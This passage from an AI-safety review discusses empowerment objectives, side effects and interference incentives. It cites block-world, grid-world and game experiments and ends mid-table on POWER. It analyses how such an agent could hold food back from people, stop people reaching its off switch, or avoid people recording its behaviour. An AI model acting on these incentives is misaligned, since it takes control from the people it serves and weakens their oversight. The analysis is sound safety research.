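How the changes affect others living there depends on how similar those others are to the builder. A second climbing agent could use the first one's staircase at once. An agent that only walks to a good position in a maze leaves nothing behind that another could use. The household robot might clear a floor in a way that suits another wheeled robot but removes the furniture its owner leans on when walking. The comparison doesn't show how much such an owner would lose, because a world that suits the builder best can still be an improvement for others.

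### Sustainable empowerment

The non-climbing agent's empowerment is high partly because its score counts places where it would be trapped. Most of the 54 locations counted are underground, and the agent never goes there because it could not return.

Salge and his co-authors point to a measure that avoids this, the "sustainable empowerment" that Kim and Polani proposed in 2009. It counts only the states from which the agent could return to where it started, possibly by another route. For the non-climbing agent, only the nine locations on the surface qualify. Its empowerment falls from log₂ 54 ≈ 5.75 bits to log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, which better describes its situation.

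Sustainable empowerment can remove an agent's reason to avoid permanent damage. Suppose the household robot can stand in 100 places, with the vase either whole or broken, and can sense both its own position and the vase. With a long horizon, ordinary empowerment counts 200 outcomes while the vase is whole and 100 once it is broken, so the robot has a reason to protect it. While the vase is whole, sustainable empowerment leaves out the outcomes in which it is broken, because the robot cannot return from them, so it counts 100 outcomes both before and after the damage. The robot would therefore gain nothing by keeping the vase whole, though it would avoid getting stuck behind a door that locks itself.

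### Lava

The other two experiments used the climbing agent and added lava, which flows down into empty space and spreads sideways over solid ground. An agent next to a block of lava dies, and after that its actions no longer move it. The only penalty for dying is the loss of all empowerment.

In the first of these experiments, a stream of lava divided a world of five by six by five blocks into a smaller and a larger part, and each agent started in the smaller part. Nearly all the agents built a bridge straight away. They usually picked up a block of earth at a safe distance from the stream, placed it over the middle of the stream and crossed. Their behaviour began to differ only after that. They usually did not remove the earth that held the lava back.

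Building a bridge takes several actions. The agent compares only the states one action ahead, but it still succeeds because each state's score covers 15 further steps. Suppose the agent is three particular actions away from getting across. About one random sequence in 1,728 starts with those three, so a sample of 1,000 often contains none. After the first action, one sequence in 144 starts with the remaining two, or about seven in the sample. After the second, about 83 start with the last one. The real chances are higher because a sequence can include detours, but they rise in the same way. Each completed action makes the sampled sequences more likely to reach the far side within the 15 steps, which adds locations to the count. The agent therefore picks up a block because having one gives it more places to go, without ever representing "build a bridge" as a goal.

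In the last experiment the lava started above ground level in one corner of a world of eight by three by seven blocks, and advanced every five turns. The agent started in the opposite corner. At first the spread cut off few locations and did not affect the agent's choices. All its options led to states with between about 55 and 65 reachable locations, close enough for random sampling to change their order. It moved to the middle, dug a little and put down some blocks. From about turn 10 the counts began to fall, and the agent adopted one of three strategies:

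- **An island.** Most often, the agent placed a block level with the lava and stood on it. Some agents connected several such blocks with small bridges, and others stayed on a single block and did nothing.
- **A cave.** The second most common strategy was to dig a hole, cover it and excavate tunnels underneath. Empowerment was very low just after the agent went underground, but eventually rose above that of an agent on an island. The agent never broke through the ceiling, which would have let the lava in.
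- **A dam.** If the agent happened to have placed or removed suitable blocks earlier, it could complete a barrier or a trench and stop the lava.

No agent died in about 50 trials. Every trial started from the same world, so the differences between trials came entirely from random sampling. Early, nearly arbitrary changes to the ground determined which strategy was available later.

Salge and his co-authors acknowledge that a designer could also have kept the agent alive with a large penalty for touching lava, but they argue that such an agent would have had no reason to enlarge its cave or connect its islands. For someone worried about side effects, this only partly favours empowerment, because the empowerment-maximising agent kept changing its world after it was safe. More room still gave it more empowerment.

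### What the block world leaves out

These experiments show that an agent can reshape its world extensively when its only objective is empowerment. They are weaker evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere. The worlds had at most 168 locations, and nothing in them was random apart from the agent's own choices. The agent always predicted the effects of its actions correctly. It was also alone, so no one else owned the earth it destroyed or moved the blocks back. The study shows representative worlds instead of reporting the average amount of change.

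The agent's sensor probably matters most. An agent that counts only its own locations loses no empowerment by permanently destroying a block. If it could also sense blocks, each loose block would add possible arrangements, as the pushable box did on the open grid, and the flying agent might then keep its blocks. Salge and his co-authors expected that a sensor for nearby blocks could lead agents to build a variety of other structures, but they did not test this.

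Mohamed and Rezende removed two of these limitations in 2015. Their agent worked from images that showed its whole small world, and it was not given a model of that world. In a room with a row of four movable boxes, its empowerment was highest near the boxes. In a maze filling with lava, it chose greedily among nine actions and kept the lava out of a corridor by laying bricks across the entrance. In another simulation, it learned to escape a predator. The defensive building therefore does not depend on a perfect model, although these were single demonstrations with no count of successes and failures.

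### Object empowerment and tools

An agent can also measure its control over a single object, which Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi call object empowerment in *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*. The actions are the same as in ordinary empowerment, but the sensor detects only the object's state, so the measure reflects how many states the agent could put the object in.

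The researchers tested it in two ten-by-ten grid worlds, where an agent had to move a can to a waste bin. The agent could push the can with its body or use a tool. A "picker" held on to the can after touching it, so the agent could carry the can and swing it round. A "broom" could only push the can.

In the first world, the agent had to fetch the picker from outside a corridor before using it. Its six-step object empowerment averaged 0.6 bits over all states without the picker and 1.4 bits with it. The value reached 4.3 bits next to the picker, or about 20 possible positions for the can, compared with at most 3.6 bits, or about 12 positions, next to the can. An agent following this measure therefore has a reason to fetch the picker before going to the can.

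Rasheed and his co-authors added empowerment to the task reward with a small weight and counted the training episodes the agent needed to find the best solution:

| World and tool | Task reward only | With ordinary empowerment | With object empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world, picker | 37,438 | 31,003 | 28,841 |
| Second world, picker | 15,555 | Not tested | 11,672 |
| Second world, broom | 52,872 | Not tested | 37,658 |

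In the second world the agent started with a tool in hand. Average three-step object empowerment was 0.23 bits without a tool, 0.28 with the broom and 0.52 with the picker. This ranking matches how useful the tools were in this task. Ordinary one-step empowerment did not distinguish the two tools, because it included every place the tool could go, whether or not the can went with it.

The agent also had a task, so these results do not show what it would have done with object empowerment alone. They do show that both kinds of empowerment draw an agent towards things it can move and tools for moving them. In the first world, agents with either kind picked up the tool earlier in training than the agent with neither. A household robot with object empowerment over the jigsaw would have a reason to find a tray that could carry it, even if nobody wanted the jigsaw moved. Rasheed and colleagues recommend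 this kind of mastery for robots that will receive a task later, but note that some tasks would not benefit from it.

### Groups of empowered agents

How an empowerment-maximising agent treats other agents depends largely on whether it can predict them. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* examines agents with continuous movements. An agent's empowerment fell when it interacted with another agent that it could not accurately predict. Agents that maximised empowerment therefore avoided collisions without being told to.

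The opposite happened in earlier simulations that Salge and his co-authors describe, in which agents could sense how many others were nearby. An agent on its own would always have had the same reading, so the agents gathered in clusters, where moving changed what they sensed.

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, extended the Gaussian-channel method to several agents at once. Each agent's actions are a signal to its own future sensor reading, and everyone else's actions are interference. For a single direction of control, the formula reduces to

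E = ½ log₂(1 + S/(N + I))

S is the strength of the agent's own influence, N is the noise in its sensor and I is the interference from other agents. With S = 3 and N = 1, an agent has 1 bit of empowerment without interference and half a bit if a neighbour adds interference of 2. The interference depends on how the other agents would use their power, so the method adjusts each agent's distribution over actions in turn until no agent can increase its empowerment by changing its own distribution.

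The researchers first joined the tips of two pendulums with an elastic tendon. Each agent controlled the torque at its own hinge and sensed its own angle. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, holding the weaker one down through the tendon. When the agents were similarly strong, both could stand upright together, but each generally had less empowerment than a strong agent that dominated its partner. With a torque limit below about 0.5, neither agent reached the upright position on its own.

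The dominant pendulum's objective had no term for its partner's loss of freedom, which was a side effect of being connected to a stronger agent. Shah and his co-authors then had the right-hand agent maximise the left-hand agent's empowerment instead. The left-hand agent stood upright over a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it could not have lifted itself.

A second experiment used a simulated flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. Each could also control its own turning. Without empowerment, the flock soon moved in a single direction and the agents' average empowerment fell, because each was increasingly constrained by the group. When every agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. In a variant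 with 100 agents, all but one maximised the empowerment of a chosen leader. The leader moved against the flock, while the others lined up with one another and gave up their freedom of direction.

These agents sensed only their own heading. In a 2019 study by Charlesworth and Turner, agents that maximised the number of different views they could reach formed a cohesive, aligned flock. The two objectives are similar, and Shah and colleagues argue that the choice of sensor matters a lot in such comparisons. An empowered agent can break up a group's order or help create it, depending on what it senses.

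Two agents that reliably respond to each other's messages can also each have high empowerment through the other's replies, without changing anything else. Belikov observes that they could collect this reward by exchanging arbitrary messages forever. If replying uses energy, one agent might refuse to answer and so lower the other's empowerment. He adds that agents that each maximise their own empowerment do not automatically maximise what the group could do together.

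### Game characters

Some of the most varied behaviour comes from computer games, where researchers have combined an agent's own empowerment with that of a human player. They call the method coupled empowerment maximisation. The character chooses the action with the highest expected value of

α₁E(character) + α₂E(player) + α₃E(transfer)

Transfer empowerment is the influence that the character's actions could have on what the player senses. Maximising it keeps the character where it can affect the player. The weights α determine what kind of character it is.

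In *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton created a companion for a dungeon game by weighting three empowerment terms at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The companion shot enemies that threatened the player, followed the player through corridors and avoided standing in the way. When both were in danger and the player was one hit from death, it sacrificed itself.

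The tests also show that a companion maximising only its own empowerment would have stayed in the middle of the room, since a corridor offers fewer places to go, and would not have defended the player. Even with the coupled objective, the companion at first treated the player as a threat and kept out of the player's line of fire, because its model assumed that all of the player's actions were equally likely, including shooting the companion. The researchers corrected this by having the companion ignore player actions likely to kill it.

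A negative weight on the player's empowerment turns a computer-controlled character into an opponent. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, mostly used weights of 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1 with a horizon of three steps. On a platform surrounded by lava, the character blocked the player's movements. When the researchers let it push, it pushed the player into the lava and stopped them from climbing back. On another map, it stood near a set of triggers and fired distant turrets at the player as they passed.

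When this opponent could also heal the player, it still pushed them into the lava, but healed them whenever they were about to die. The player remained too weak to get back to the platform. Keeping the player alive added to the opponent's own empowerment, because it could still affect them, while the player's empowerment stayed low. When the researchers reduced the weight on the opponent's own empowerment, it let the player die. The experiment shows that an agent can value keeping someone alive for the control this gives it. It does not show that empowerment alone makes an agent hostile, because the objective was hostile to the player by design.

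Both studies describe selected scenes, whereas a master's thesis from Aalto University, *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, tested the method in 39,240 runs on 120 maps with varying rules. A search algorithm played alongside one of three differently weighted characters. The character meant to be hostile lowered the player's score compared with a character that acted at random, but the one meant to be supportive gave no measurable help.

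## Whether maximising empowerment conflicts with avoiding disruption

The agents in the block world were alone, so they could damage their surroundings but could not get in anyone's way. A robot in a house can do both. In their 2018 paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues wrote that maximising empowerment would encourage an agent to avoid irreversible side effects but also give it an incentive to interfere. They repeated the claim in 2020. They did not prove the claim or test it on an agent that maximises empowerment, but both parts of it follow from the definition of empowerment under certain assumptions.

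### Why the agent would preserve its options

The argument that the agent would avoid irreversible damage has four premises:

1. The agent prefers states with higher empowerment. In a deterministic world, these are states from which it can reach more outcomes that it can tell apart.
2. An irreversible change puts some outcomes out of reach for good.
3. The change does not bring at least as many new outcomes within reach.
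4. The agent's sensor and horizon cover the outcomes it would lose.

The first two premises are true by definition, but the others can fail.

An irreversible change can make more outcomes reachable than it rules out if the horizon is short. Suppose a robot stands in one cell of the open grid, surrounded by glass that it can smash with a single action but cannot repair. It senses its own position and whether the glass is whole. With a horizon of five steps, it can leave the glass alone and stay where it is, or smash it and use the other four steps to reach any of 41 cells. That makes 42 outcomes, or 5.39 bits. Once the glass is broken, the robot can reach 61 cells in five steps, or 5.93 bits, so smashing the glass raises its empowerment by about half a bit.

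Breaking the glass no longer raises the robot's empowerment if the horizon is long enough. On a grid of 100 cells that the robot has time to cross, it has 101 possible outcomes while the glass is whole and 100 after it breaks. The robot could already reach anything it can reach after an action, by starting with that action. In a finite, deterministic world where nothing changes on its own and the robot can stand still, no action can raise its empowerment at a very long horizon. If the robot also senses the whole state, every irreversible action lowers it. Such a robot would stay behind the glass forever, because breaking out would lower its empowerment by about 0.01 bits.

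The flying agent in the block world destroyed blocks because it looked only 15 steps ahead and open space saved it time. A robot with a short horizon could break a vase for a similar reason. If it can see and push the broken pieces, ten pieces allow far more arrangements than one vase, so it might have more options after breaking the vase.

The argument also fails if the robot cannot sense the vase, because it then loses no empowerment by breaking it. Salge and colleagues point out that a designer can focus empowerment on particular aspects of the world by calculating it from only some sensor readings. This could make the robot value the vase, but the designer would then need a list of things worth protecting, which a general objective was supposed to make unnecessary.

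An agent that estimates its empowerment from random action sequences can miss a loss even when its sensor covers it, because a sample tends to leave out outcomes that few sequences reach. Salge and his co-authors point out that such an agent might not notice losing access to a distant state, but would react to a nearby loss. They find this attractive because nearby problems are usually more urgent, but it gives a robot little reason to protect a vase at the other end of the house.

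### Why the agent would interfere

Empowerment depends on which outcomes the agent can still bring about, regardless of who removed the others. An agent that maximises it therefore has as much reason to stop a person from removing an outcome as it has to avoid removing that outcome through its own actions. This leads to interference only if the person's action would remove outcomes that the agent can sense, the agent can prevent the action in time, and preventing it does not remove more outcomes than it preserves.

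Suppose an agent can end up in any of eight positions, and a person is about to eat a dish of food. If the person eats it, the agent has eight possible outcomes. If the agent holds the dish back and can still decide whether the person gets it, each position can occur with the dish either eaten or uneaten, which makes 16:

| | Agent senses its position and the dish | Agent senses only its position |
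|---|---|---|
| The person eats the dish | 8 outcomes, 3 bits | 8 outcomes, 3 bits |
| The agent holds the dish back | 16 outcomes, 4 bits | 8 outcomes, 3 bits |

An agent that senses the dish gains one bit of empowerment by interfering. It does not have to act immediately, because it already has 4 bits while the dish is on its way. But once waiting any longer would let the person eat, the agent has to take the dish to keep its options open. Empowerment measures only what an agent could do, but when other people are also acting, the agent may have to act to preserve those options.

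The agent does best to keep the dish and never hand it over, but it gains nothing from depriving the person of food as such. If it threw the dish away, it would have eight outcomes left, the same number as if the person had eaten it. If it could also put the dish down in any of the eight positions, it would have 8 × 9 = 72 outcomes, or 6.17 bits, and so even more reason to keep the dish.

The incentive disappears if the agent cannot sense the dish and the dish does not affect anything else it senses. But if the person would sit down to eat and block two of the eight positions, allowing the meal would leave the agent with six outcomes, or 2.58 bits, and it would again have a reason to prevent the meal.

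A robot that senses the dish has a reason not to knock it on the floor, but also a reason to keep it from the person. Without the sensor, the robot has neither reason, so a designer cannot use the sensor to get only the desirable behaviour.

One objection is that people would respond to the robot's interference. If holding back the dish led someone to switch the robot off one time in four, whatever the robot did next, its empowerment would fall to ¾ × 4 = 3 bits, and it would gain nothing by interfering. A higher risk of being switched off would deter it. However, it could keep all 4 bits by stopping people from reaching the switch.

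Another objection is that people often create options for a robot, for example by unlocking a door, and an agent that maximises empowerment has no reason to prevent this. It would interfere selectively, and people would welcome some of its interference, such as catching a vase that the cat has knocked over. But the vase and the dish are equivalent in terms of empowerment, because in both cases the robot saves one bit by stopping an event that would otherwise have happened.

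### Penalising only a fall in empowerment

Krakovna and her co-authors considered a repair. Instead of rewarding the agent for high empowerment, a designer could penalise it only when its empowerment is lower than in the baseline state s′:

d = max(E(s′) − E(s), 0)

The person also eats the dish in the inaction baseline, so an agent that lets this happen has 3 bits in both states and receives no penalty. If it holds the dish back, it has 4 bits but receives neither a penalty nor a reward, so it no longer has an incentive to interfere.

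This penalty handles repeated damage better than relative reachability does. If a robot can break each of ten vases independently, each whole vase contributes one bit to its long-horizon empowerment. The penalty for breaking the tenth vase is therefore as large as for the first, whereas relative reachability adds less than a thousandth for the tenth.

However, the penalty overlooks substitutions. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, which then breaks. Suppose that by default a person eats the sushi and the vase survives. The agent can then end up in eight positions with only the vase left or, if it breaks the vase, in eight positions with neither object. If it makes the swap, it can end up in eight positions with only the sushi left and eight with neither. It can reach 16 outcomes in both cases, so its empowerment is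 4 bits and the penalty is zero.

Relative reachability does penalise the loss. The world now has 24 possible states, excluding the starting situation with both objects, which the agent cannot return to. The agent can no longer reach the eight states in which the vase survives, so the undiscounted penalty is 8/24 = 1/3.

Penalising rises in empowerment as well as falls would not help, because the swap causes neither. Empowerment measures only the size of a set of outcomes, so an agent could make up for a broken vase with any unrelated gain, such as clearing a path to more places within its horizon. Krakovna and her co-authors wrote that they did not know how to define an empowerment-based measure that would avoid interference. The method they proposed in 2020 tracks which states the agent can reach.

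### The future-task method

The 2020 method is based on the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else. An agent that has broken the vase can't later put flowers in it. Turner and colleagues later gave this idea a formal basis by modelling an agent that learns its true objective after a delay. On its own, though, this reasoning also gives the agent a reason to hold back the dish, since a later task might involve it.

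At each step before the current task ends, the agent receives a bonus for its ability to complete possible future tasks:

b(s) = β(1 − γ) Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability of future task i. Each future task is to reach a particular goal state, and the method treats all goal states as equally likely. Vᵢ(s) is the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent would need to reach the goal. β sets the importance of future tasks. The factor 1 − γ is the probability that the current task ends at this step and a new one begins, and it becomes 1 when the task has ended.

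If γ is close to 1 and the world is deterministic, the sum in this bonus is roughly the fraction of all states that the agent can still reach. If the agent also senses the whole state and can stand still, its long-horizon empowerment is the logarithm of the number of those states. The bonus and empowerment therefore rank states in almost the same order, so an agent with this bonus should have the same tendency to interfere as one that maximises empowerment.

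To apply their interference test to this bonus, Krakovna and colleagues added up the discounted bonuses that the agent would collect, without any task reward, under a policy π from the starting state s₀:

W(π) = E[b(s₀) + γb(s₁) + γ²b(s₂) + …]

The incentive exists if some policy has a higher W than the default policy.

In their simplest example, the world has two states, x₀ and x₁, with no way back from x₁. Suppose the dish is uneaten in x₀ and eaten in x₁. The default policy leads to x₁, but the agent can instead stay in x₀. Staying scores higher whenever

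F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1)

With γ = 0.99, the agent has an interference incentive unless a future task with the goal x₁ is at least 100 times as likely as one with the goal x₀.

To remove the incentive, the method adds a simulated reference agent that has followed the default policy since the start. Both agents set out for the same goal, and the real agent is rewarded only when both have arrived. If N′ is the number of steps the reference agent needs, the value of task i becomes

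Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(N, N′)]

If the reference agent cannot reach the goal, the task is worth nothing, whatever the real agent does. In the reference agent's world, the person has eaten the dish, so the real agent earns no bonus for holding it back. If the real agent swaps the dish for the vase, it loses the value of every task that needs the vase, because the reference agent could still have completed those tasks. The method gives the right result in both examples. It produces the same incentives as relative reachability in a deterministic world.

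*Low impact agency* rewrites the value as γ^N′ × γ^max(N − N′, 0). The first factor is a weight that makes a delay matter less for states that were already far away. With γ = 0.99, a ten-step delay lowers the value by 0.096 for a state the reference agent is already in, but by only 0.035 for a state 100 steps away from it.

The method provably removes interference incentives if the world is deterministic and the designer has already chosen a default policy. The larger of N and N′ is never smaller than N′, so no policy can earn a larger bonus at any step than the default policy does, and therefore none can have a higher W. The proof does not show that the default policy leads to good results. That policy only represents what would happen without the agent, so that the agent is not held responsible for it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also distinguishes a baseline for measuring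 impact from a standard for judging performance. As an example of such a standard, it cites Kosoy's proposal to use the expected performance of an agent that always leaves decisions to a human.

The proof fails if the environment involves chance. Krakovna and her co-authors describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, but should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. If the real and the reference agent both do nothing and chance affects them independently, the vase survives in both worlds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the real agent guards the vase, this rises to 0.9, so the agent has an incentive to interfere. The incentive would disappear if the same chance events happened in both worlds, because the probability would then be 0.9 either way. Using the same random seed achieves this in a simulation,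 but the researchers did not know how to do it outside simulations.

### Testing the future-task method

The researchers tested agents with different bonuses in five grid worlds. Two were the sushi and box worlds from the 2018 experiments, and in a third, a vase stood on the shortest path to the goal. The last two were puzzles in which the agent collected two or three coins and could reach them faster by pushing boxes where it could not retrieve them. Each coin disappeared when collected, so the agent could not complete these puzzles without irreversible actions.

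The table gives the average number of interferences (for the sushi) or side effects (for the other worlds) per episode:

| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no default policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks with default policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
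| Neural-network estimate, no default policy | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Neural-network estimate with default policy | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The agents with a future-task bonus but no default policy are the closest equivalent to agents that maximise long-horizon empowerment alongside a task. With the exact calculation, they avoided every side effect in the static worlds but interfered by taking the sushi in every episode, as both halves of the original claim predict. Adding the default policy stopped this interference without increasing side effects.

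The exact calculation ran out of memory in the largest puzzle. The neural network allowed the method to run there, but the agent still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no bonus. For the exact agents, the researchers tested eight values of β and chose the highest at which the agent still earned the full task reward. A designer could do the same for a new task, whereas the 2018 experiments used a hidden score to choose the weight.

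### Unpredictable people as noise

A person can also reduce an agent's empowerment by being hard to predict. Suppose the agent leaves the dish to someone who eats it half the time. The agent may sense any of 16 outcomes, but it controls only its own position, so its empowerment is 3 bits, the same as if the person were certain to eat. Avoiding the person does not recover the lost bit here, but in other situations avoiding an unpredictable person can recover lost empowerment.

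*Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* tested this with two simulated discs, each 30 centimetres wide, on a flat surface. The first disc accelerated constantly and could turn by up to 45 degrees at each step. It sensed its own position and speed. The second disc either turned at random, moved in a straight line or stayed still. To calculate four-step empowerment, the researchers simulated each of 625 sequences of turns ten times.

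The risk of a collision substantially lowered the first disc's empowerment only if the second disc moved at random. When the first disc chose its turns greedily from a range of starting points, only three of its paths ended in a collision with the random disc. Most of its paths ended in a collision with the disc that moved in a straight line, because the result was predictable and did not reduce the first disc's control.

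The agent was therefore avoiding unpredictability, not contact. A robot that could predict its owner's every step would not have this reason to keep out of the way, even if the owner disliked being bumped into. The researchers note that the agent would avoid all collisions if its model predicted that they would damage its motors, and suggest that a designer could alter the model to produce this behaviour. They also speculate that a robot with a longer horizon might approach an unpredictable person to learn how they move, since better predictions would increase its empowerment later.

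These discs could deal with noise only by keeping away from its source or colliding with it. An agent with more power could restrain the source instead. In Shah and colleagues' pendulum simulation, a strong agent held down a weak one that was tied to it. In their simulated flock, by contrast, one agent's influence on another fell steeply with distance, and was about 700 times weaker between agents 1.8 to 3.5 units apart than between closer ones. An agent that can reduce interference by moving away has less reason to restrain its neighbours than one that is tied to them.

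A related objective can lead agents to stop things around them from moving. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, trained agents to minimise the entropy of the states they visited, as estimated by a learned model that also covered things out of view. The researchers give the example of an agent that fences in a goat so that it always knows where the goat is. In tests without any external reward, an agent with a small field of view learned to permanently freeze dots moving around a room, and others learned to trap a bouncing box or shoot monsters. The researchers warned that, without safeguards, such an agent might trap or destroy living things, and that several robots with this objective would probably learn to disable one another.

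Rhinehart and colleagues also trained an agent to maximise an estimate of its empowerment based on its current view. It looked at the dots and the box somewhat more often than an agent acting at random, but did not take control of them. They point out that empowerment concerns control over future observations, whereas their own objective concerns the underlying state. The result fits the argument that an agent has no reason to interfere with things its sensor does not cover, but only weakly supports it, because they did not repeat the test with a wider view and the method only approximates empowerment. Freezing a dot also removes the option of choosing where to stop it, so even an agent with an exact measure might have left the dots moving.

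### When the two aims agree

Whether an agent that maximises its own empowerment also avoids disruption depends on five conditions:

| Condition | The aims agree if | The aims conflict if |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The agent itself would cause a permanent loss of options | Someone else is about to use something up, or the agent can rearrange things to suit itself |
| Sensor | It covers what the agent might damage | It misses what the agent might damage, or covers what people want to use up |
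| Horizon | It is long enough to include the later uses of an object | It is so short that damage saves time, or long enough to give the agent a stake in people's later actions |
| Other agents | There are none, or the agent can simply keep away from them | They reduce the agent's options and it can restrain them |
| Weight against a task | The task reward outweighs the gain from interfering, but not the loss from damage | Interfering costs the agent little or no task reward |

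The weight is harder to set than it appears from the table. Suppose a designer gives a robot w points for each bit of empowerment, in addition to its task reward. The robot can save one bit by walking around a vase and another by going out of its way to hold back a dish. If each detour reduces its task reward by two points, the robot makes both when w is above 2 and neither when it is below. The designer could choose a weight that makes the robot go around the vase but not hold back the dish only if the detour around the vase happened to reduce the task reward by less.

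Klyubin's advice to keep one's options open, "everything else being equal", suggests using empowerment only to break ties. A robot that followed this advice would still break a vase if avoiding it meant taking a longer route, as it usually does. It would also take the dish in the original sushi experiment, where the agent could do so without lengthening its journey.

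## How empowerment differs from impact and from power

A robot that gains from every extra bit of empowerment has a reason to hold back the dish, so a designer might try penalising empowerment instead. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) considered this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a way to limit side effects and explained why the simplest version would fail. Their counterexamples show that an agent with little empowerment can still be able to do great damage. Alexander Turner and his co-authors later argued that empowerment also mismeasures power, meaning the ability to achieve many different goals.

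### Penalising empowerment

Amodei and colleagues wanted an agent to stay out of positions from which it could easily cause side effects, even if it had no plan to cause any. They would prefer, for example, that a cleaning robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. A penalty on irreversible losses costs the robot nothing until the water spills. A penalty on empowerment applies as soon as the robot has the bucket, because empowerment depends on what the robot could do. The agent would receive

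r(s, a) − β · E(s′)

Here r is the task reward, s′ is the next state and β is the penalty per bit of empowerment. An agent locked in a small room has low empowerment, and an agent with a key has more because it can soon get out and affect other things. The penalised agent would leave the key alone unless having it raised the task reward by more than the penalty.

This penalty also removes the robot's reason to hold back the dish. In the earlier example, the robot had 4 bits of empowerment if it kept the dish and 3 bits if the person ate from it, so letting the person eat now lowers the penalty by β at every step after the meal.

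### Precise control and large effects

The trouble, according to Amodei and colleagues, is that empowerment measures "precision of control over the environment more than total impact". Suppose an agent can press a button that cuts off the electricity to a million houses, or leave it alone. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the input, and a choice between two actions has an entropy of at most one bit:

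I(A; S′) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂ 2 = 1 bit

The number of houses does not affect this calculation. Even if the agent's sensor reports on every house separately, the agent can bring about only two of the possible combinations, so the button gives it one bit of empowerment, the same as a switch for a single lamp. If a designer raises β until the robot stays away from the button, the robot will stay away from lamps as well.

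The opposite error occurs when someone writes down everything the agent does. On the open grid, the agent's 3,125 sequences of five actions lead to only 61 cells, so empowerment is log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits. If the notes count as part of the outcome, each sequence has a different outcome. Empowerment then rises to log₂ 3,125 ≈ 11.61 bits, the maximum for five actions and five steps, even though the only new effect on the world is some ink on a page.

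| What the agent can control | Empowerment this adds | Largest change it could cause |
|---|---|---|
| One lamp | 1 bit | One lamp goes out |
| A button for a million houses | 1 bit | A million houses lose power |
| A thermostat with eight settings | 3 bits | One room becomes too hot or cold |
| Notes on its five moves | 5.68 bits | Different words on a page |
| A separate switch for each of a million houses | 1,000,000 bits | A million houses lose power |

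The last row assumes the agent can set all the switches within its horizon. It could then cause the same blackout as with the button, but the penalty would be a million times as large. The notes also matter for safety, because an agent with this penalty would have a reason to avoid people who record its behaviour.

Empowerment, measured in bits, depends on how many outcomes an agent can choose between, regardless of how much they differ. A designer who wants to penalise a blackout more than a dark lamp needs another scale. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner (2018) wrote that impact "isn't quite about information-theoretic empowerment" and defined it instead as a change in the ability to achieve goals, which is the idea behind attainable utility preservation. The scale then depends on the choice of goals. For example, if there is a separate goal of keeping the electricity on in each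 house, a permanent blackout across a million houses affects a million goals, while a fault in one house affects one.

### Breaking a vase to remove an option

The third counterexample concerns the difference between potential and actual change. While a vase is whole, an agent can leave it whole or break it, and that choice gives it one bit of empowerment, which it loses once the vase is broken. The penalty therefore subtracts β from the agent's reward at every step while the vase is whole. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted penalties for never breaking it add up to β/(1 − 0.99) = 100β. If β is 0.1, the agent will break the vase at once unless doing so would lose it more than 10 points of task reward.

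The same bit gives an agent that maximises empowerment a reason to protect the vase. Reversing the sign of the objective therefore exchanges one kind of disruption for the other:

| | The vase | The dish |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for empowerment | The robot protects it | The robot keeps it from the person |
| Penalty on empowerment | The robot breaks it | The robot lets the person eat, or throws the food away |

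Throwing the food away removes the fourth bit sooner than the meal does, so the robot receives a smaller penalty. The robot could also reduce its empowerment harmlessly by shutting itself in a cupboard or letting someone switch it off, but then it could not do its task.

If the designer penalises the robot only when its empowerment exceeds a baseline, the level it would have had by doing nothing, the robot has no direct incentive to break the vase. Picking up the key is still penalised. But if the robot needs the key, which adds one bit of empowerment, it can avoid the penalty by also breaking the vase, which removes one bit. This is the counterpart of the swap between the sushi and the vase, in which an unrelated gain hid a loss.

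Amodei and colleagues still saw some promise in the approach. They took empowerment as evidence that a simple measure can capture a very general notion of influence, and left finding better versions to later research.

### POWER

Turner and his co-authors chose to measure how useful a state would be to an agent whose goal is not yet known. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined a quantity that they write in capitals:

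POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The reward function R gives each state a reward, and E[ ] is the average over a chosen distribution of such functions. V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s onwards under R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no influence over its current state. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a weighted average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

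In a simplified version of their main example, an agent in a hallway can go into a room on the right, go into a room on the left, or switch itself off, and it can never come back. Each room has two places. The agent can stay at either place in the right-hand room, but in the left-hand room it can stay at only one and has to leave the other after one step. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

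If the agent is off, it collects the reward of that one state forever, which averages 1/2. In the right-hand room it can settle at the better of two places, and the larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3. In the left-hand room, the better place may be the one where it cannot stay, and it can then collect that reward only on every other step. Starting from the place where it can stay, its POWER is

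(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

which approaches 7/12, or about 0.58, as γ approaches 1.

| Where the agent is | Empowerment | POWER for γ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 0 bits | 0.50 |
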